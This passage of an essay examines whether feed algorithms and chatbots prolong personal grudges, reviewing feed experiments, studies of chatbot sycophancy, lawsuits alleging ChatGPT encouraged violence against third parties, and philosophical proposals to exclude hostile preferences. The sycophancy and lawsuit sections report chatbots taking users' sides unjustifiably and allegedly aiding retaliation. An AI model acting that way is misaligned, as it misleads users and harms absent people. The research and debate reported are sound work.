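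Larger and longer experiments have found no effect on animosity between parties. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed how people felt about the parties. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what people saw from like-minded sources for three months in a study of 23,377 users, and concluded that these sources were not polarising. Even leaving Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election had no measurable effect on polarisation,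 according to research cited in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

These results are compatible with Piccardi's because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi's extension removed nearly all of the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed mostly unchanged. A chronological feed removes only the hostility that the algorithm had added, and it also changes everything else. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people who saw little about politics, and those people would have had few hostile posts to remove.

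Switching an algorithm off may also not undo the effects it has already had. In Gauthier's experiment, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but people who switched the other way did not move back. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Users kept following such accounts after switching the algorithm off. The earlier Facebook result therefore does not show that the algorithm never influenced anyone's politics. But these lasting effects cannot explain the results for animosity between parties, which did not change in either direction.

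Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the 2020 election, which reduced misinformation. In the Facebook study, the ordinary algorithm might therefore have compared less well with a chronological feed, although their evidence is about misinformation, not hostility.

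All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a limited number of people. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards anger, people with chronological feeds will see those posts too. Comparing these people with users of algorithmic feeds would then understate the algorithm's effect on everyone.

### Whether they change what people do

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), by William Brady and colleagues, tested behaviour as well as attitudes. Brady's team used Bluesky because it allows outsiders to build their own feeds. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by recency. The third reduced the influence of extreme users,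 mainly by ranking very frequent posters lower.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content increased most under engagement ranking. Before the election, they were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed, and after it they were nearly 80% more common. Kellogg Insight gives a post-election figure of 57.3% for political posts alone, so the higher figure is probably for outrage. The third, diversified feed consistently contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

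Brady says in Kellogg Insight that the third feed made no decisions about content, but Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The paper's supplement shows that the system did label posts for toxicity and constructive dialogue. If the feed used those labels, some of the fall in toxicity came from removing toxic posts directly, which makes the benefit of quieting extreme users harder to judge. The enjoyment result is also limited because participants had to log in twice a day, so the experiment could not show whether people with a calmer feed would otherwise have used Bluesky less.

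Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking also made users think their own network disliked the other party more. That could matter in a feud, where a man who thinks his whole family wants revenge may feel obliged to take it. But participants did not post, like or share differently. This result is less worrying than an earlier one from four studies of simulated feeds, with 7,295 participants. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that participants overestimated how normal emotional and partisan posts were, and that this was linked to a greater intention to write such posts themselves. Intentions in a simulation may not carry over to real accounts.

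The Bluesky experiment is therefore evidence against a feed quickly turning ordinary users into aggressors. It is weaker evidence about the few people who write most of the hostile posts, because a large change in a handful of them could barely affect an average over 2,000 users, and a handful is enough to keep a feud going. The experiment also didn't measure retaliation outside the platform, which users have to carry out themselves. If Ruth Marren wanted Osler's licence revoked, she would still have to spend an afternoon filling in forms after reading about him all morning.

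## Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes its own replies, so if Ruth Marren asks whether she was wrong to accuse Paul Osler in front of the neighbours, it can tell her that she wasn't. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a social form of it, in which the chatbot approves of the user's actions or character. A chatbot can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

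### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers train chatbots to write replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the quality of replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher than that of replies that did not. A reward model that learns from such ratings will also score agreement highly, whether or not anyone intended it. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026) calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of learning from what users prefer. Cheng and colleagues think this effect has probably already changed the chatbots people use, but they tested finished products and did not trace it through training.

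Friendliness may be another cause. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite research in which training chatbots to be warmer made them more sycophantic. They suspect that the instructions companies add to their public apps have a similar effect. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which tested a questionnaire on 877 people, found a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic a chatbot seemed. Training a chatbot to be less sycophantic may therefore also make it seem less empathetic.

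Quarrels are a hard case because the rater usually can't check the reply. If a chatbot agrees that Nice is the capital of France, a rater can look it up, but in a quarrel the chatbot and the rater have only the user's account. Ruth's account leaves out the slug pellets, because she doesn't know about them, and probably a few things she does know.

The other difficulty is that Paul gives no rating. Suppose Ruth would give 6 out of 7 to a reply that backs her and 5 to one that asks what evidence she has. Training on her ratings favours the reply that backs her. If Paul also rated the replies, and gave them 1 and 6, the averages would be 3.5 and 5.5, and training would favour the question about evidence. Leaving him out pushes the chatbot towards being a request-granter, even if nobody designed it as one. Hired raters with no stake in the quarrel might do better than Ruth, but they too would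 read only her side.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. There were three sets of prompts:

- For 3,027 general requests for advice, the chatbots' rate of endorsement was 48% above that of human advisers, who endorsed the user's action 39% of the time.
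- The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had decided that all of these people were, but the chatbots affirmed their actions in 51% of cases.
- The last set was 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents or forging a supervisor's signature. The chatbots endorsed 47% of them.

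The 48% and 49% appear to be percentage-point differences, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and no rate can be 49% higher than zero.

The Reddit posts are the closest to a feud, but the 51% is hard to interpret. A chatbot that answered at random would score about the same, so the figure could reflect poor judgement as well as favouritism. To separate the two, Klem and Peters gave chatbots 1,000 quarrels, each told once by one party and once by the other, and allowed only a verdict of guilty or not guilty. A chatbot found both parties not guilty in a quarrel between a 15-year-old, who was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother, who wanted to know whether she had been wrong to go.

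Random guessing would clear both parties in 25% of quarrels. DeepSeek's chatbot did so in 82.3% when the researchers used its API (the connection meant for programmers) and in 43.0% when they used its public website. The other three chatbots (ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) did so more often on their public sites, ChatGPT by 24 percentage points. Most published tests use the API, so they may understate the problem for ordinary users. Some of these results could reflect leniency, because the chatbots had only two verdicts to choose from and could not answer that neither person had done much wrong.

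### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to affirm the user or not to, and the affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

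Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the effect of the affirming reply compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
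| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had received disapproving replies from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

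Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of the replies made a detectable difference to these judgements. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their influence. They also influenced participants more if those participants thought the adviser was objective. According to Stanford University (2026), chatbots rarely say outright that the user is right and tend to use neutral, academic-sounding language. When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

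Participants preferred the chatbots that had this effect on them. They trusted the affirming version more and were 13% more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

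Following users' stated preferences would have made feeds calmer in the Twitter research, but with chatbots the stated preferences are themselves the problem. People's informed preferences are arguably different, because many of Cheng's participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and might have liked it less if they had known it would have agreed with anybody.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but it did not make them detectably less sure of being right or more willing to make amends. Knowing that chatbots are sycophantic may not be enough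 if each user assumes the chatbot happens to be correct in their own case.

### Objections to the experiments

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions just after a short exchange. They did not find out whether anybody later apologised, how the other person reacted or how long the quarrel lasted. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the quarrels discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have owed no apology, and the affirming chatbot may have been right to tell them so.

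The other chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so its criticism may account for part of the gap. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones instead. In their experiment with 1,099 people, talking to the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

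These results are the best evidence against the idea that sycophancy feeds grudges. They don't quite contradict Cheng's, because someone can feel more in the right without thinking worse of the other person. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. If so, removing the flattery won't have much effect unless the chatbot also disagrees openly.

Meng's letter also objects that Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with strangers on the internet, when people in real life are sycophantic too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes this objection at length. If Ruth would otherwise turn to her sister, who has never liked the Oslers, the assistant may not make her any more stubborn than she would have been. The published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Cheng et al., 2026), defends the comparison by arguing that many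 people treat AI as a neutral outside opinion, but concedes that a comparison with close friends might come out either way.

Unlike a chatbot, a sister may know Paul, may have noticed the slug pellets, and will have to live with the results of her advice. In another experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, with 592 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough, and expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. An assistant that satisfies Ruth may therefore keep her from the conversation that would have corrected her.

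### When both sides ask

Suppose Ruth accuses Paul at his gate, before anyone has written to the council, and he swears at her. That evening they each describe the argument to an assistant and ask who was in the wrong.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant tells both of them that they were in the right. | Measured. Klem and Peters found that chatbots often clear both parties. |
| 2. Both feel surer of their case and less willing to apologise. | Measured by Cheng and colleagues, but only against a disapproving chatbot. |
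| 3. Neither of them apologises. | Inferred from stated intentions and from letters written in an experiment. |
| 4. Each takes the other's silence as a further wrong. | Inferred. |
| 5. Both go back to the assistant with the new complaint. | Partly measured. People say they would return, and nobody has followed a quarrel to see whether both sides do. |
| 6. One of them asks for help with retaliation and gets it. | Inferred. Some lawsuits allege it. |

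The letters give a rough idea of how much step 3 could matter. If Ruth and Paul each independently had a 75% chance of apologising, there would be a 6% chance that neither did. At 50% each, that chance would be 25%. A moderate drop in each person's chance of apologising can make a quarrel four times as likely to go without any apology. This probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the alternative is an assistant that criticises both of them, and because apologising in a letter for researchers is easier than apologising at Paul's gate.

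Step 4 is the weakest. It is plausible because victims in Funk and colleagues' experiments cared a good deal about whether the offender acknowledged the wrong, but many quarrels also end in silence. Ruth might feel so vindicated that she loses interest in Paul. No experiment has tested whether people who have just been told they are right are more likely to retaliate or to let the matter drop.

An assistant could interrupt the sequence at the first step, without knowing who was right, by telling each neighbour that it had heard only one side. The company that runs it may have both neighbours' accounts of the quarrel, and comparing them would show where they conflict, but few people would confide in an assistant that checked their neighbour's conversations.

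### Whether developers have reduced it

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. A common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

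Users pushed back against Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user did not. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) found something similar in controlled tests that kept the situation the same and changed how the user described it. Emotional pressure or a plea for validation often made models more sycophantic. Angry users are likely to supply both, so chatbots may be least likely to offer a second opinion to the people who most need it.

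Anthropic then created artificial relationship conversations with the same kinds of pushback and trained newer models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the replies against Anthropic's written principles. It tested the models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else changes between models. The grader was also a version of Claude, though staff checked a small sample of its grades by hand.

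This is good evidence that a developer can reduce the problem, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Klem and Peters, writing in November 2026, still found high rates in the chatbots they tested, though the Claude model they used was Sonnet 4.6, not one of the newer models Anthropic had trained this way.

Developers trying to reduce sycophancy could also make their models too critical of users. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another training method and reports both how sycophantic and how over-critical the resulting models are, because reducing one can increase the other. An assistant that blamed every user would do well on a sycophancy test but would be useless to someone whose neighbour really had wronged them.

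### Lawsuits over violence against other people

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged users to harm someone else. The courts have not established these claims, and the cases are far more extreme than most quarrels. Many also concern delusions, which differ from ordinary grudges.

Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report on a lawsuit over a Connecticut case in which a man named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne, and then himself. The suit claims that ChatGPT radicalised him against her over months of conversations, when it should have challenged his delusions and directed him to help. The suit calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" and claims that she could not protect herself from a danger she could not see. She is an extreme example of the absent party, who has no chance to correct what the user tells the assistant.

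Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a woman in California sued anonymously in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. She says he sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She argues that he could not otherwise have produced such convincing documents so quickly or in such numbers. If she is right, the assistant made it easier for him to take revenge. OpenAI had suspended his account, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge temporarily ordered the company to keep it suspended.

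The case closest to a two-sided quarrel involves a married couple. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that James Gates, who survived an alleged attempt on his life in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2026. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that his suit alleges ChatGPT fuelled his wife's false beliefs that he was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing if they divorced, then helped her plan to kill him. He calls the chatbot an "echo chamber". Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police.

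State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. Their central claim is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust. They allege that it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

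OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards and working with the states on industry-wide rules. This reply addresses the claims about teenagers more directly than the claims about violence against others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

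If the plaintiffs prove their claims, they will show that an assistant can contribute to violence, but not how often it does. The suits could also change what developers train for, because the risk of paying damages would give a company a reason to consider people who never rate its replies. That would do little for Paul Osler, who would probably have no grounds to sue because the Marrens' complaint was lawful.

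## Leaving hostile preferences out of the count

An AI that refused only unlawful requests would still have written the Marrens' complaint. Another remedy is for the AI to ignore hostile preferences when it works out what people want. It would still consider Ruth Marren's wish for a safe street or a quiet evening, but her wish to see Paul Osler ruined would give it no reason to act. Harsanyi proposed this kind of exclusion for his own theory, and other writers have proposed broader ones.

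### The objection from numbers

In a sum of preferences, enough small gains can outweigh any loss to a victim, as the feud between the Dunmores and the Kells showed. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that its members are upset merely to know that a small minority lives among them. With enough prejudiced people, the sum may favour removing the minority. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses this example and cites Harsanyi's 1988 admission that if Nazis outnumbered Jews by enough, killing all the Jews would be the policy with the highest total.

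R. M. Hare, a defender of utilitarianism, replied in Sen and Williams's collection that nobody is likely to meet such a case. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Sadists are no more of a problem, in his view, because a sadist's pleasure is normally smaller than his victims' suffering, he can often find substitute pleasures or be cured, and letting him have his way does enormous damage to everybody else.

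Hare also had an explanation for why the invented cases seem so damning. People usually rely on simple moral principles from their upbringing, which suit the situations they are likely to face. Somebody with unlimited time and information could work out the best action in each case, and the answer in a bizarre case might well shock us. Our shock would not show that the answer was wrong, because our principles were not meant for such cases.

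Chang replies that Hare was thinking about how intensely each person wants something, but weak desires are enough if many people share them. Chang also argues that even if our intuitions can mislead us in unusual cases, Hare does not show that they mislead us in this one. Chang adds that there are more ordinary cases, such as immigration restrictions, where counting the satisfaction of prejudice as a benefit could tip a close decision. The internet has also made lopsided numbers more realistic than they were in Hare's day, since a hundred thousand strangers can each mildly enjoy seeing one person lose her job.

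Giving hostile preferences less weight would not solve the problem. In that feud, the victim of the first killing loses 15 and his nine relatives lose 1 each, for a total of 24, and each avenger gains 3.

| Weight on the avengers' gains | Avengers needed to justify the killing |
|---|---|
| Full | 9 |
| Half | 17 |
| One hundredth | 801 |
| None | No number is enough |

For this reason Chang favours excluding such preferences altogether.

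Amartya Sen objected to counting hostile preferences even when the number of people who hold them makes no difference. If only utilities count, taxing a rich man to help a poor one is just as good as letting the poor man torture him for pleasure, provided each man's utility is the same in both cases.

### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi wanted to exclude all clearly antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In Sen and Williams's collection, he argues that our moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. Somebody with hostile preferences remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded when deciding what counts as good for society. On this view, an assistant that refused to write Ruth's letter would still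 have reason to help with her taxes.

Harsanyi's argument for excluding hostile preferences is attractive because it relies on the same goodwill that gives a utilitarian a reason to count preferences at all. But his theorem does not include the exclusion, and according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people who argue for aggregating preferences in AI alignment usually appeal to the theorem.

If the machine leaves out the avengers' gains, the first killing in the Dunmore and Kell feud scores −24 instead of +6. The machine then refuses to help, so a feud that depends on its help never starts.

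The exclusion also deals with the cases where looking further ahead led the machine to choose more deaths. A settlement worth only 0.5 to each person now scores higher than any killing. If the offer of a settlement stays open, the machine gains nothing by letting three people die first. Helping spiteful Dunmores kill all ten Kells now scores −195 instead of +105.

Excluding hostile preferences does not protect people from those who want something other than revenge. Suppose the ten Dunmores have no quarrel with their neighbour but would each gain 3 from having his field. Their preference is not hostile, because they would be just as happy if he gave them the land and moved away, so it still counts. If killing him is the only way to get the field, the score for killing him is again +6. The exclusion therefore answers the objection from numbers only when the larger group's preferences are hostile.

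An assistant that considers only its user's wants would need to do more than disregard the hostile ones. Even if it disregarded Ruth's wish to ruin Paul, any small benefit to her, such as getting the parking space his taxi takes up, would be reason enough to write the letter, because the assistant would still give no weight to his livelihood.

### Excluding every want about other people

Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion. He would count personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, but not external preferences, which concern what other people should have. If a white applicant to a law school favours segregation because it improves his own chance of a place, his preference is personal. If he favours it because he despises black people, it is external. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes a person's prospects depend on how much other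 people like or respect him, which he called a form of double counting.

A formula in Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, shows how this happens. Russell supposes that Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob)

A person's caring factor towards Bob, C, is positive if she wishes him well and negative if she wishes him ill. When a machine adds up everybody's utilities, the weight on Bob's well-being is 1 plus the sum of other people's caring factors towards him. If twenty people care about him at 0.1 each, his weight is 3, three times that of somebody without friends. If eleven people dislike him at −0.1 each and nobody else cares, his weight is −0.1, and the machine can raise the total by making him miserable.

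Harsanyi's original exclusion would remove the negative factors and leave the positive ones, so Bob would still benefit from being popular. Dworkin's would remove both, giving everyone a weight of 1. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that altruistic preferences should also be excluded.

Ng argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that if a mother wants her son to do well, counting her wish as well as his welfare counts his welfare more than once, so Ng would leave the wish out. If she feels happy when she hears that he is doing well, Ng would count her happiness as a separate benefit.

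Ng is writing about concern for others, but the same distinction gives an uncomfortable result when applied to grudges. The Dunmores' wish for a Kell to die would not count, but any pleasure they felt at his death would. With ten avengers, the count would favor the killing if each felt more than 2.4 units of pleasure. The example gives each of them 3. If they expect that much, the victim is safe only if revenge turns out at least a fifth less enjoyable. That may happen, since Carlsmith's students predicted their moods so badly, but a man's life should not depend on it.

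The charge of double counting doesn't prove much by itself because, as Chang points out, it already assumes that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant the phrase only to summarise his argument, which is that utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so a utilitarian cannot be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews should get less because of who they are.

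Chang thinks this doesn't show a contradiction, because a utilitarian could believe that the Nazi is wrong and still count his preference. But the utilitarian would then be carrying out other people's moral views in proportion to their popularity, including views she thinks are false.

Dworkin's exclusion also seems too broad. He would ignore even an ascetic's wish to live on very little so that other people can have more. Chang would count moral and political wants about how a person lives his own life, but not those about how others live. Ruth's wish never to ride in Osler's taxi would count, whatever her reasons, but her wish that nobody else ride in it would not. An AI could often apply this rule without judging how malicious she was.

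### A theorem about sovereignty

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reaches a similar rule by proof. The main axiom, individual sovereignty, is that when two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. If Osler's licence affected nobody but Osler, his preference would decide the matter, however many people wished him ill. Mori also assumes that individuals and society rank risky options consistently, and that nobody minds how their own fortunes happen to be correlated with other people's. Society's utility must then take the form

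U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

where uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value to person i of what happens to person i. This looks like Harsanyi's formula, but wants about other people have disappeared from the utilities. At most they can help to set the weights.

The assumption about correlation is doubtful for revenge. A man who wants his attacker punished wants him to suffer if the attack happened but not otherwise, so he does care how his own fortunes and his attacker's are correlated. The theorem therefore fits plain spite better than a victim's desire for revenge.

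The rule can also go against what everybody wants. Suppose the Marrens and the Oslers could ruin each other, and each family would lose 5 from its own ruin but gain 6 from the other's, so both would prefer mutual ruin to peace. Mori's formula scores mutual ruin at −10 because it leaves out the pleasure each family takes in the other's loss.

A machine that followed the formula would probably be right to refuse, but it would break Harsanyi's condition about unanimous preferences.

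 Chang would give unanimity priority over fairness, so he would presumably let the families ruin each other if every member of both wanted it.

### Reasons a person with a grudge could accept

An AI that excludes some of a person's wants is open to the complaint that it is imposing its designers' values. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, tries to avoid this by finding reasons for the exclusion in people's own preferences, or in the practice of adding them up. He calls the process "laundering" preferences and offers five grounds for it:

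- What people choose can misrepresent what they want, for instance because they lack information.
- People may agree to give up their meddlesome wants if everyone else does the same.
- A person may have a want that he wishes he did not have.
- One want may imply another that conflicts with it. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because other people recognise the man's dignity, so he needs society to go on respecting it.
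- The reason for counting preferences at all is human sympathy, which cannot require anyone to help a sadist.

The second ground works well between equals such as the Dunmores and the Kells. Each side has ten members and something to fear, so both could sensibly agree that the machine should ignore their wish for revenge. This ground works badly for Williams's minority, because a large, secure majority has nothing to gain from the bargain. Goodin accepts that there are "persistent minorities" whose forbearance the majority will never need, and that only moral principle can explain why a majority would tolerate rules protecting them.

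The third ground would apply to a man who was ashamed of his grudge, but not to Joseph Tarn if he thought he owed the grudge to his brother. The argument about the sadist is ingenious, but it gives Venner little protection. Tarn may need other people to see Venner as a responsible adult who deserves blame, and they can do that while Venner's garage closes. The remaining argument, the appeal to sympathy, is Harsanyi's again. It is probably the best of the five, but it persuades only people who already think sympathy is the reason for counting preferences.

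### The case for counting them

J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. He thought we find sadism repugnant because sadists invariably do harm. Since the utilitarian sum already includes that harm, on his view it would be a mistake to subtract the pleasure as well.

Smart's view is most plausible when the pleasure harms nobody. If Tarn lies in the bath imagining the garage on fire and then does nothing about it, it is hard to see why his enjoyment should count for less than if he had imagined winning the lottery. Harsanyi's argument does not show that it should. If goodwill cannot oblige me to help Tarn hurt Venner, then Tarn's pleasure is no reason to hurt Venner, but it may still be good for Tarn. A narrower exclusion would therefore be enough, under which hostile satisfaction never counts in favour of harming its target but can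 count otherwise.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that if counting external preferences is double counting, as Dworkin complained, then leaving them out is "undercounting", which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. A woman may care more about her children's future than about anything that happens to her. If the machine counts only what she wants for herself, it leaves out most of what matters to her but counts everything her selfish neighbour wants.

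This is a serious problem for Dworkin's exclusion. It would count outsiders' wish to sleep without hearing gunfire, but not their wish for a feud to stop for the families' own sake. Harsanyi's original exclusion does better because it keeps benevolent wants. But Hart's point still has some force. If Tarn has thought about little but his brother's death for years, an assistant that helps him with everything except Venner is ignoring what he cares about most. Chang replies that a preference based on unequal concern for other people differs in kind from a preference about one's own life, so equal treatment does not require counting both.

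### Three hard cases

Hostile preferences are easy to exclude when someone says he wants an enemy to suffer, but many people with grudges say something else, and some of them are right.

Tarn might say that he feels no malice and wants justice, because four years was too little for his brother's life. Harsanyi counted only personal preferences, not moral ones, so he would exclude Tarn's demand whether it comes from resentment or from principle. That may seem harsh, since a bigot's demands are excluded too, but whether Venner deserved a longer sentence doesn't depend on how strongly Tarn wants it or how many relatives agree with him. An AI could treat Tarn's demand as a claim to assess on its merits instead of a want to satisfy, but a system that only adds up preferences has no means of assessing it.

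Goodin gives a reason to be careful with claims of this kind. He argues that people tend to hold back their selfish wants in public debate and speak in terms of principle, which filters out some objectionable preferences but not "principled malevolence". A grudge that its owner sincerely describes as justice is a good example.

In the second case, a mother wants the man who murdered her daughter to go to prison. Her wish for him to suffer doesn't count, but prison may still be justified. If prison counts as −20 for him and the added safety counts as +0.1 for each of 500 neighbours, the total is +30 before any of her preferences are included. Some of her other wants also count, such as not having to meet him in the shops.

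The difficulty comes if he is old, bedridden and no danger to anybody, because then the neighbours gain nothing from his imprisonment and the sum is higher if he is released. Harsanyi could answer that we should judge general rules by their effects on everyone's expectations and incentives, as he did with promises. A rule of releasing murderers once they seem harmless might encourage others to kill. That could well justify keeping him in prison, but the mother might reasonably feel that this reason leaves out her daughter.

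In the third case, Tarn asks for help with a business plan for a tyre shop. He doesn't mention that it would be across the road from Venner's garage, or that he means to run it at a loss until Venner goes bankrupt. Nothing in the request is hostile, and the assistant would help anybody else who made it.

Motives can also be mixed, as with Dworkin's law-school applicant. Tarn may want to ruin Venner and also like the idea of running a shop. Dworkin thought voting could not separate the two kinds of preference. He defended individual rights partly because they rule out decisions that external preferences are especially likely to have produced, without anyone having to examine each voter's reasons.

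### Whether an AI could tell the difference

Goodin distinguishes two kinds of filter. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the calculation, while an output filter, such as a right, forbids certain results whatever the calculation favours. Goodin prefers input filters because he thinks that counting a degrading preference insults its target even if it has no effect on the outcome. Output filters have a practical advantage for an AI, which can apply them without knowing the user's motives. For example, it can refuse to help with any killing. But it can't refuse to help with every complaint to a licensing office, because some of the drivers complained about are dangerous.

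An input filter has to identify motives, and behaviour can be a poor guide to them. Russell points out that envy counteracts caring, so it may be hard to distinguish someone who cares a lot but is envious from someone who cares only a little. Suppose that, besides caring about Bob, Alice loses E for each unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. Her utility is then

w(Alice) + C × w(Bob) − E × (w(Bob) − w(Alice))

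With C = 0.5 and E = 0.2, this comes to 1.2 × w(Alice) + 0.3 × w(Bob). Dividing by 1.2 changes none of Alice's choices and gives w(Alice) + 0.25 × w(Bob), which is also the utility of someone with no envy and half as much concern for Bob. A machine that only observed Alice's choices could not tell which of these two people she was, so it would not know how much envy to remove.

People often tell an assistant their reasons, so it has more evidence than their behaviour alone. But if Ruth discovered that it refused hostile requests, she could pose as a worried passenger and ask for the same letter. A passenger whom Osler really had put in danger might sound angrier than Ruth, and an assistant that treated anger as a sign of malice would turn that passenger away.

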